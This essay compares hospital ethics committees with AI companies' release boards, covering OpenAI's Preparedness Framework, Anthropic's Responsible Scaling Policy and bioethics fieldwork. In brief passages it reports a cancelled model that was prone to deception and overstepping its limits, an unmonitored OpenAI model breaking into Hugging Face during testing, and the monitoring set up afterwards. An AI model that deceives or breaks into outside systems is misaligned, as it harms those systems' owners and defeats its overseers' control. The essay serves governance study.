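# How internal AI safety review boards decide in practice and on paper

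## What hospital ethics committees and AI release boards do

A hospital ethics committee helps staff, patients and families with ethical questions about care. An AI release board, which companies call by various names, is an internal body that reviews whether the company may deploy an AI model and under what safeguards. Both matter most in contested calls, which are decisions where informed people inside the organisation (including, in a hospital, the patient's family) disagree about whether to go ahead.

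Few outsiders have watched an AI release board decide a disputed case. But researchers have studied hospital ethics committees for decades, along with research ethics boards, which must approve research on people before it starts (in the United States, these are called institutional review boards, or IRBs). These studies are the best available guide to how expert reviewers behave when a powerful colleague wants to go ahead.

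### Two disputes about who may overrule whom

In April 1975 friends found Karen Quinlan, aged 21, unconscious after a drug overdose. Doctors put her on a respirator, and she remained in a vegetative state. After some months her parents asked the hospital to take her off the respirator and let her die. Her physicians and the hospital's administrators refused, regarding this as euthanasia and therefore murder. The American Medical Association then took the same view, according to the bioethicist Mark Aulisio, who tells the story in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016). Because the physicians and administrators agreed, the parents had to look outside the hospital for someone who could overrule them, and in 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court did.

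The AI dispute concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her account calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, but she gave it under penalty of perjury and, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among top executives*, she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive.

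Both disputes were about who may overrule the person in charge. Quinlan's physicians had the authority to decide until a court took it from them. In Murati's account, the argument was first about whether the board would see the model at all, which matters because even a board with full power to refuse a release can't stop a model that is never submitted to it.

### How an ethics consultation runs

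In an ethics consultation, a hospital's ethicist, small team or committee helps staff, patients or families with an ethical question or dispute about care. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a procedure for a single consultant, which Orr and Shelton developed over about twenty years of bedside work and teaching.

A hospital ethics consultation begins with a request, usually by phone or in person. The consultant finds out whose idea it was, since a doctor may have written the formal request at the suggestion of a nurse or chaplain. The consultant then tries to state the ethics question, which is often the hardest part of the job. "Can you help us figure out what to do?" does not count as an ethics question. Some requests turn out to be about a breakdown in communication.

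Next the consultant asks whether the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient's hospital care, knows about the request. Most hospital policies allow a consultation over that doctor's objection, which Orr and Shelton say is very rare. Other hospitals give the attending physician a veto, and some have no written rule. Orr and Shelton think that anyone involved in a patient's care should be able to ask for a consultation, but they will not do a formal one without the attending physician's knowledge. They will sometimes keep the requester's name confidential. If the requester doesn't want the physician to know about the request, they offer only a private conversation about how to cope.

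The consultant reads the patient's chart, then talks to the bedside nurse, the physicians, perhaps a social worker, and sometimes the patient's regular doctor, whom hospital staff often overlook. The consultant almost always visits the patient and usually talks with the family. In many cases the consultant also arranges a conference, which the attending physician, a social worker or the consultant may lead.

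The consultant then adds a report to the patient's chart, on the day of the request if possible. It contains the ethics question, the patient's story, a short assessment, a discussion of the relevant ethical standards and, usually, one to four recommendations. Because consultation is advisory in almost all institutions, Orr and Shelton warn against commands such as "stop the ventilator". The consultant instead writes that stopping it would be ethically permissible, or that it would not be permissible to let a son override his mother's wishes. The patient, the family and the physicians then make their own decisions.

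One of their sample reports, based on a real patient, concerns a newborn girl close to death. Her parents, who were Jehovah's Witnesses, refused blood transfusion and ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Leading specialists elsewhere predicted a 70–80% chance of intact survival with ECMO. The neonatologist, who was the attending physician, asked whether to seek a court order. The consultant replied that the doctors could wait a short while out of respect for the parents, but should approach a judge before it was too late to save the child, and should keep the parents fully informed. The consultant gave advice, the physicians chose when to go to court, and only a judge could overrule the parents. In both this report and the second sample report, the doctor in charge, whose plan was under review, requested the consultation.

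### From the Quinlan ruling to the accreditation requirement

American hospitals had experimented with committees before Quinlan. In the early 1960s a Seattle hospital had only 17 places in its long-term dialysis programme, and a committee made up mostly of lay people weighed candidates' occupation, income, marital status and "future potential". Critics called it the "God Committee". In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court suggested a more modest role for ethics committees, which might advise in cases like Quinlan's as an alternative to the courts. The judges mostly meant groups of physicians who would assess a patient's prognosis. Aulisio thinks they suggested this partly because they feared a flood of lawsuits.

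A presidential commission endorsed the committees in 1983. It expected them to review cases and offer non-binding advice (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018, *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*). In the same period, federal "Baby Doe" rules required aggressive treatment for severely impaired newborns, with narrow exceptions. By late 1984, the American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics had both endorsed ethics committees, preferring them to government investigation of such cases. Hospitals thus had a practical reason to set up a committee even if they did not want its advice, because it could keep judges and officials out of these cases.

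About 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in the early 1980s, and more than 60% had one by the end of the decade. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of Nancy Cruzan, a Missouri woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted her feeding tube removed. The court let Missouri's strict standard of evidence stand, but it also recognised a competent patient's right to refuse unwanted treatment. The public argument that followed led to a federal law on informing patients of their rights. In 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began to require a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical issues in care, which it had previously only recommended. By the late 1990s more than 90% of hospitals had a committee.

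Most of that growth came before the requirement, so accreditation can explain only the last part of it. The Joint Commission did not specify what a "mechanism" was, and no federal law has ever required an ethics committee. By contrast, Congress mandated research ethics boards in 1974, and federal regulations govern them. The growth figures count every hospital that has an ethics committee, regardless of how often the committee changes a physician's plan.

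### What a release board reviews, and when

A release board works mainly from test results. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The board compares the results with the company's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that the company says will require stronger safeguards. It then considers whether the planned safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends safeguards to company leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of directors, oversees safety decisions.

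OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections after the model crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

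Safety review can begin long before launch, because a dangerous model can also do harm inside the company. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

A release board can therefore do more than approve or reject a model. It can recommend further tests, stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a delay. It can also approve part of a package. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes how a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4. The most drastic outcome is cancellation, as in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. The model was more prone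 than its predecessors to deception and to overstepping its limits in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that a private firm should not make such decisions.

The cancellation also shows that a launch date can be moved. In the AMA Journal of Ethics, the emergency physician Jeremy Simon distinguishes the urgency of a failing patient from the staff's feeling that it is time to decide. He argues that only a failing patient can create a true ethics emergency. A company sets its own launch dates, and pressure from rivals does not create an emergency in Simon's sense.

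When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders usually learn about a review from this document, after the decision.

### Authority on paper and in practice

An advisory body makes recommendations and leaves the decision to others, while a body with binding authority can stop a plan by refusing to approve it. Ethics consultation is nearly always advisory, whereas the decisions of research ethics boards are binding. AI companies have both kinds of body. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is advisory, but Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board that can stop its model releases* that in 2024 the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gained the authority to delay launches.

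Gasparetto and colleagues describe a long disagreement over whether ethics consultants should recommend a course of action or only help the parties talk. Under the 2011 standards of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, consultants should avoid picking one option when several are ethically justified, but should recommend against a plan they regard as clearly unethical. An advisory role therefore allows consultants to openly oppose a physician, though how often they do so is an empirical question.

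Deference means letting the party whose plan is under review make the decisive judgement, usually because of that party's expertise or rank. Some deference is sensible, since the neonatologist knew more about ECMO than the ethicist did. It becomes a problem when reviewers treat the expert's knowledge of the medical facts as authority on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and for whom.

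Routinization means turning difficult questions into standard cases handled by habit, form or template. Orr and Shelton note that a standard set of four headings helps new consultants avoid missing something important. But a consultant can fill in all four without noticing that the case is unusual.

Conflict avoidance means handling a dispute so that no one has to overrule anyone openly, for example by treating it as a communication problem. A teaching case in the AMA journal shows how hard this can be to tell from good practice. Mrs Ludford has been in a vegetative state for five years and has probably now had a massive stroke. Her clinicians all favour comfort care, while her husband and children want everything done. The family will not meet the ethics consultant because several of the hospital's physicians sit on the committee. The commentators, Hannah Lipman and Tia Powell, see a breakdown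 in shared decision making and suggest mediation, clarification of hospital policy and coaching for the clinicians, whose language has probably made matters worse. These steps may well help, but mediation and coaching don't settle when clinicians may decline to offer a treatment the family demands, which is one of the questions Lipman and Powell list.

An observer can learn little about these habits from easy cases. A reviewer who agrees with the person in charge may have been persuaded by the evidence or may have deferred to rank, and the written record can look the same either way. In a contested decision somebody has to give way, so it is easier to see who has authority.

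### Why organisations adopt rules they do not fully follow

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, arguing that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world regards them as proper. A school or hospital that has the expected offices and procedures looks legitimate, and legitimacy brings money, staff and protection from criticism. But the expected procedures may get in the way of the work or clash with one another. Managers can resolve the problem by keeping the structure but letting daily work depart from it. They avoid inspecting the work closely, and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

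This need not involve an intent to deceive. The people who write a rule may believe in it, and the people who work around it may believe they are dealing with an exception. The history of hospital committees fits the first half of the theory fairly well, since hospitals faced outside pressure to have a "mechanism" and nobody defined what it had to achieve. Whether the second half also holds depends on what the committees do once they exist. Similarly, an AI company's published safety framework can reassure customers and governments whether or not it ever delays a product. The bypass that Murati described would be a breach of procedure, but decoupling requires a pattern of breaches.

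### Corresponding roles and kinds of evidence

| In a hospital | In an AI company | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physician | Product or research leader | Is in charge of the plan and usually wants to go ahead |
| Ethicist or ethics committee | Safety reviewer or release board | Examines the plan, then advises or, with binding authority, refuses |
| Patient, with family | The absent public | Lives with the result |

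A hospital ethics consultant can ask the patient directly what he or she wants, while an AI safety reviewer has to work out the public's interests without that kind of conversation.

Researchers can learn from company documents who is supposed to decide and at what stage, but not whether anyone follows them. Fieldwork in hospitals gets closer to practice because the researcher hears the argument before anybody writes up the result, though it usually covers only a few sites and people who know they are being observed. Observing research ethics boards provides a check because those boards can refuse approval. If their members also defer, a lack of formal power cannot fully explain the deference.

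Consultation records cover many more cases but contain only what the consultant chose to write. Orr and Shelton say that when they are closely involved in a case, their recommendations tend to rest on a consensus they helped to build. The chart may then show little of any disagreement that came before the consensus. Surveys can show how common a practice is, to the extent that people describe their own conduct accurately. A randomised trial can measure whether offering consultation changes the care patients receive, but it doesn't show who gave way to whom.

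The evidence on AI companies is thinner. Interviews with reviewers give an inside view, but they depend on memory and on what employees feel free to say. System cards and other company accounts show what the company released and the reasons it gave, but the company writes them itself, after it knows the outcome. Leaks and court testimony reveal disputes that no company would choose to publish. They are a poor guide to how often boards fail, because they tend to come from people who have fallen out with one another and because a review that went smoothly rarely ends up in court.

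## What company documents say about who decides

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first company framework for managing catastrophic risk from its own AI in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that California, New York and the European Union have used them as a basis for regulation. The frameworks leave a lot out. A December 2025 study rated twelve of them against 65 criteria, and their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use would score only 52%.

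A company that writes its own framework wants to look careful, and it gains little by making its safety group look weaker than it is. The framework is therefore most credible where it limits the reviewers' power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both contain such limits.

### OpenAI: from test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

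Before each release covered by the framework, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper investigation, perhaps with outside experts or a laboratory study. The SAG uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores.

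The SAG then reviews the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. None of these three options is a plain recommendation not to release the model. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for a group that wants people to follow its recommendations, but it means a reviewer who favours a long delay has to defend that position from the start.

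"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation and accept the remaining risk, or decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt" that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by withholding its advice. A chief executive who relied on this clause would not need the kind of lawyer's clearance Murati described, but the tests and the report to the SAG would still be required.

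The board of directors has authority over leadership and may reverse its decisions or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information from leadership. Leadership can overrule the SAG, which can't overrule anyone. The framework gives the power to reverse decisions to the whole board, but Peters reported in 2024 that the SSC itself could delay launches. Both can be true, since a board can delegate its powers, but the framework doesn't mention the board doing so.

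The board can only reverse a decision it knows about. OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes", but no rule requires anyone to tell the committee that leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. The SAG also has no written right of appeal. An employee may report a suspected violation of the framework, but rejecting the SAG's advice would not be a violation, because the framework allows it.

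Leadership also appoints its own advisers, the members of the SAG, for renewable one-year terms. It chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not name the members or set a minimum size or voting rule. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. But the framework has no rule about recording minority views, so the record of a five-to-four split could look the same as that of a unanimous recommendation.

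The SAG has the final say on whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear. It also approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm might come about, and these descriptions shape the tests. These powers let the SAG take on a case that a product team might prefer to treat as routine.

The framework appears to bind leadership too when a model is rated Critical. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself specifies that standard, so the rule is less strict than it first appears. The company wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it did. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is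 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework.

### Anthropic: two executives and an occasional veto

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. It provides for no committee like the SAG. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body of trustees, oversee the process.

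The main document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

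Sending the comments to the board is useful because Anthropic's board should then see the objections that colleagues raised along the way, while OpenAI's board might learn only what the SAG concluded. Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share the report with all staff who held regular clearance. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

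Anthropic does not state what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree, for example if the chief executive wants a release and the RSO opposes it. If both must approve, the RSO has a veto. But the policy also doesn't specify to whom the RSO reports. If the RSO works for the chief executive, using that veto would mean openly refusing their boss.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so many models are released between reports. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" decisions about development and deployment, but the policy does not specify which decisions are relevant.

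In one situation, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report rather than just receive it. This applies when Anthropic argues that a model's risks are acceptable partly because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, and that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Either body can then stop the plan by refusing, so people other than the executives who want to proceed have binding authority.

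The policy does not specifically assign anyone to decide when the argument plays a "major role", but it gives the RSO general responsibility for judgement calls about interpretation. The RSO may therefore decide whether a decision he or she has just approved needs anyone else's approval. An RSO who wanted to avoid a dispute could describe the comparison with rivals as a minor consideration.

### When an outside reviewer comes in

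Anthropic also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. A review is required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewer publishes its disagreements with the report, subject to confidentiality.

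This review ordinarily comes after the decision. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report before it goes to the board and the LTBT, and the outside reviewer receives it up to a week after the board and the LTBT do. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the review earlier so that the board and the LTBT would have the results when they consider the report. For now, an outside reviewer can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but can't delay the current one.

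The compulsory review also depends on a capability threshold that is hard to apply. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic can conclude this if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the change log on its website that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

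On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it reported in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the rule on outside review refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without clearly triggering the review.

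### How Anthropic handled its own lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on how well it had followed the policy in its first year. It said that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

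The lapses were small, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about them if it only wanted to look good. In response, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible. They also narrowed the gap between rules and practice by changing the rules to fit the practice.

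An outside firm now checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the decisions were right. A committee that completed every form but judged poorly could still pass, which is a familiar risk when decision-making becomes routine.

### The two sets of rules compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The SAG | Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues comment |
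| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive or delegate; the board, by reversing the decision | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board or the LTBT if the case rests largely on a comparison with rivals |
| Are the members named? | No | No |
| Is dissent recorded? | Not stated; OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning | Not stated as such; internal comments go to the board and the LTBT |
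| Are reasons published? | Yes, for major releases, with possible redactions | Yes, in Risk Reports, with possible redactions |
| Are internal models covered? | Some, depending on their abilities | Some, depending on their abilities and use |

The table compares only written powers. Anthropic's directors, like any company's, may have authority under company law that the safety policy does not list. The policy has no rule for when to use that authority, except where the case rests on a comparison with rivals.

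### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's framework also covers major AI agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially exceed existing abilities. A model with High cybersecurity ability needs safeguards against pursuing harmful goals of its own before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development.

All of this depends on the company knowing roughly what a model can do. In 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated its abilities, as Constantin reported. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. The monitoring system samples every token, or small piece of text, and is designed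 to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. Because monitoring is required, nobody has to argue for it each time, an advantage of routine that the hospital comparison can easily obscure.

OpenAI may go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. That would create a decision point long before launch, when a delay might cost less and fewer people outside the company would be waiting for the product.

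Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if the company determines that its risks could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. They always cover models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model meets the risk threshold, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Under these rules, Anthropic mostly explains its decisions after the model is in use. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company has an earlier check. But the policy requires no specific review at that stage, apart from the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions.

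### When rivals release riskier models

Both companies allow a competitor's behaviour to affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

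OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release raises the risk in the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm. This has some force, because refusing to give dangerous help protects fewer people when another model already gives it. The condition about remaining more protective also prevents the worst kind of race. If two companies both obeyed it, they could not keep citing each other as an excuse, because only the more careful one could cite the other. However, every company could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer, provided it judged that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

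When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but a reviewer could give weight to a rival's product in an ordinary assessment without anyone announcing that the standard had changed.

Anthropic has moved further from its original position. According to GovAI, its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed some flexibility. If the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until it could. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now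 separates the plans the company expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone can't achieve what they could together. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

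Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. It does not promise to delay when capable rivals are careless, which is the situation that led to the rewrite, and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

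The main difficulty with Anthropic's argument is that every company can make it at the same time. Each can see itself as the responsible developer that must stay in the race, and none fully knows its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its answer is mostly procedural. If it relies on the argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures, along with the required approval from the board and the LTBT, make the argument more awkward to use than OpenAI's equivalent, although Anthropic's covers a much larger retreat.

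### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both cover how companies manage severe risks. According to OpenAI, the document is the framework the California act requires, and it sets out the company's technical and organisational procedures for catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, it serves as the public summary of a longer safety and security framework.

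The document is more specific about which companies are responsible internally than about which people are. OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American operating company, is responsible for complying with the California act. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, and its board of directors oversees severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain whether this oversight includes the power to stop a release. The Irish board would be a serious check if it could keep a model off the European market, but it would add little to what the SSC already does if it only received reports.

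The legal framework covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it considers the risk acceptable, it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A later reviewer could then check for those conditions instead of reassessing the whole argument.

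But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, "informed by" the SAG's recommendations. For details of who decides, the document refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets the chief executive overrule the SAG or proceed without it. OpenAI evidently believes that it can comply with both the California act and the EU code while keeping its release board advisory, which would mean that neither makes an internal board's refusal binding. A regulator or court might take a stricter view.

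The process for changing the document is also largely internal. The SAG, the Head of Preparedness and several other senior staff can propose updates, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The Head of Preparedness may now have a different role. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

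Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the California act's definitions in separate compliance documents. The veto it gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) therefore comes from the company's own rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose removing the veto, and the board can approve the change after consulting the LTBT but without its consent.

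## Deference, routine and avoided conflict in hospital fieldwork

Sociologists have spent months or years on hospital wards to see how people use their formal authority. Most of the classic studies followed doctors, nurses and counsellors in their ordinary work, and only a few followed ethics consultants. The ward studies are still relevant to ethics committees, because ward staff have usually decided what kind of question a dispute raises before anyone considers requesting a consultation.

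### How ethical questions became medical ones

Renee Anspach, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, spent 16 months observing and interviewing doctors, nurses and parents in two neonatal intensive care units. Anspach's *Deciding who lives* (1997) is about the sickest babies, who might be dying or might survive with serious disabilities. Swanbrow reports in *Parents, doctors, nurses don’t always agree about treating newborns* that doctors, nurses or parents disagreed about active treatment in 41% of the 75 cases.

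Doctors were more likely than nurses to predict a good outcome, and the two groups used different evidence. The doctors had limited daily contact with the babies and relied more on measurements such as brain scans. The nurses were with the babies constantly and noticed how a baby responded and whether it made eye contact. Three of the 28 doctors mentioned such cues, compared with 16 of the 27 nurses. We can't tell from Anspach's counts whose predictions were more accurate.

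Deciding whether to treat such a baby involves a medical question, what will probably happen to the child, and a moral one, whether the likely result justifies the treatment. People who disagree about the moral question can end up arguing about the medical one. Eye contact seems like a mere impression next to a brain scan, so the doctor tends to win that argument. The doctor may then have settled the moral question too, without anyone discussing it.

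Professionals often did not ask parents directly whether their baby should live or die. They had already decided, and they used various strategies to get the parents to agree. Anspach called her chapters on this "Producing assent" and "Diffusing dissent". Many of the staff believed that involving parents in the decision was unfair and would leave them feeling guilty. Anspach disagreed about the guilt, citing social psychology research suggesting that parents who make an informed choice, with time to weigh the alternatives, are less likely to feel guilty afterwards. The staff may have meant to be kind, but keeping parents out of the decision also protected it from challenge.

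Decisions also depended on which parent was present. When another hospital transferred a newborn to the unit, the mother was sometimes still a patient at the first hospital, so the father took most of the responsibility for deciding, although no rule gave him more authority. Fathers often insisted on active treatment, while mothers, who would do most of the daily care for a disabled child, were more hesitant.

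Robert Zussman, a sociologist at the State University of New York, found doctors turning moral questions into technical ones in adult intensive care too. For his book *Intensive Care*, he observed medical rounds, conducted interviews and systematically reviewed hospital records. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, he spent 1985 to 1987 in a 14-bed unit at a New York teaching hospital that mainly treated poor, Black and Hispanic patients, and 1989 in a 22-bed unit at a teaching hospital in a middle-class suburb of Boston.

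In triage, the choice of which patients get scarce treatment, the doctors Zussman studied disregarded cost, age and social worth, unlike the Seattle dialysis committee. They mainly considered whether treatment would be futile. This was an improvement in one respect, since it kept them from ranking people by their value to society. But a doctor who declares treatment futile has also decided how small a chance of recovery is too small, which is partly a moral judgement.

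A capability threshold can work in the same way on a release board. Reviewers find it harder to relax the standard for a favoured product. Staff who report that a model is below the threshold have also largely decided that its risk is acceptable, although their job was only to measure what it can do.

Besides futility, admission to a full unit often depended on whether a doctor argued strongly for the patient. *Life in the Hospital* (Zussman, 1993) reports that private physicians would do this for their own patients. The unit's staff were less willing, because they were less attached to individual patients and more concerned about the unit and one another's convenience. Both groups acted on consistent principles, but together they could produce unequal care. Members of a release board also have to keep working with the colleagues whose plans they review, which gives them a similar reason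 not to push too hard for people they have never met.

These doctors recognised that patients had a right to decide the general direction of their care, and often encouraged them to use it, but resisted when a patient's decision became more specific and technical. For instance, a doctor may sincerely agree that a patient should not have to endure pointless treatment, but still expect to decide alone whether another week on a ventilator is pointless. Someone's support for a principle is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when it conflicts with a plan.

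Zussman also thought that some of the doctors' support for patients' rights was a "flight from responsibility". Handing a hard decision to the patient could be easier than making it. A doctor who says that the choice belongs to the family may therefore be showing respect or avoiding a hard decision.

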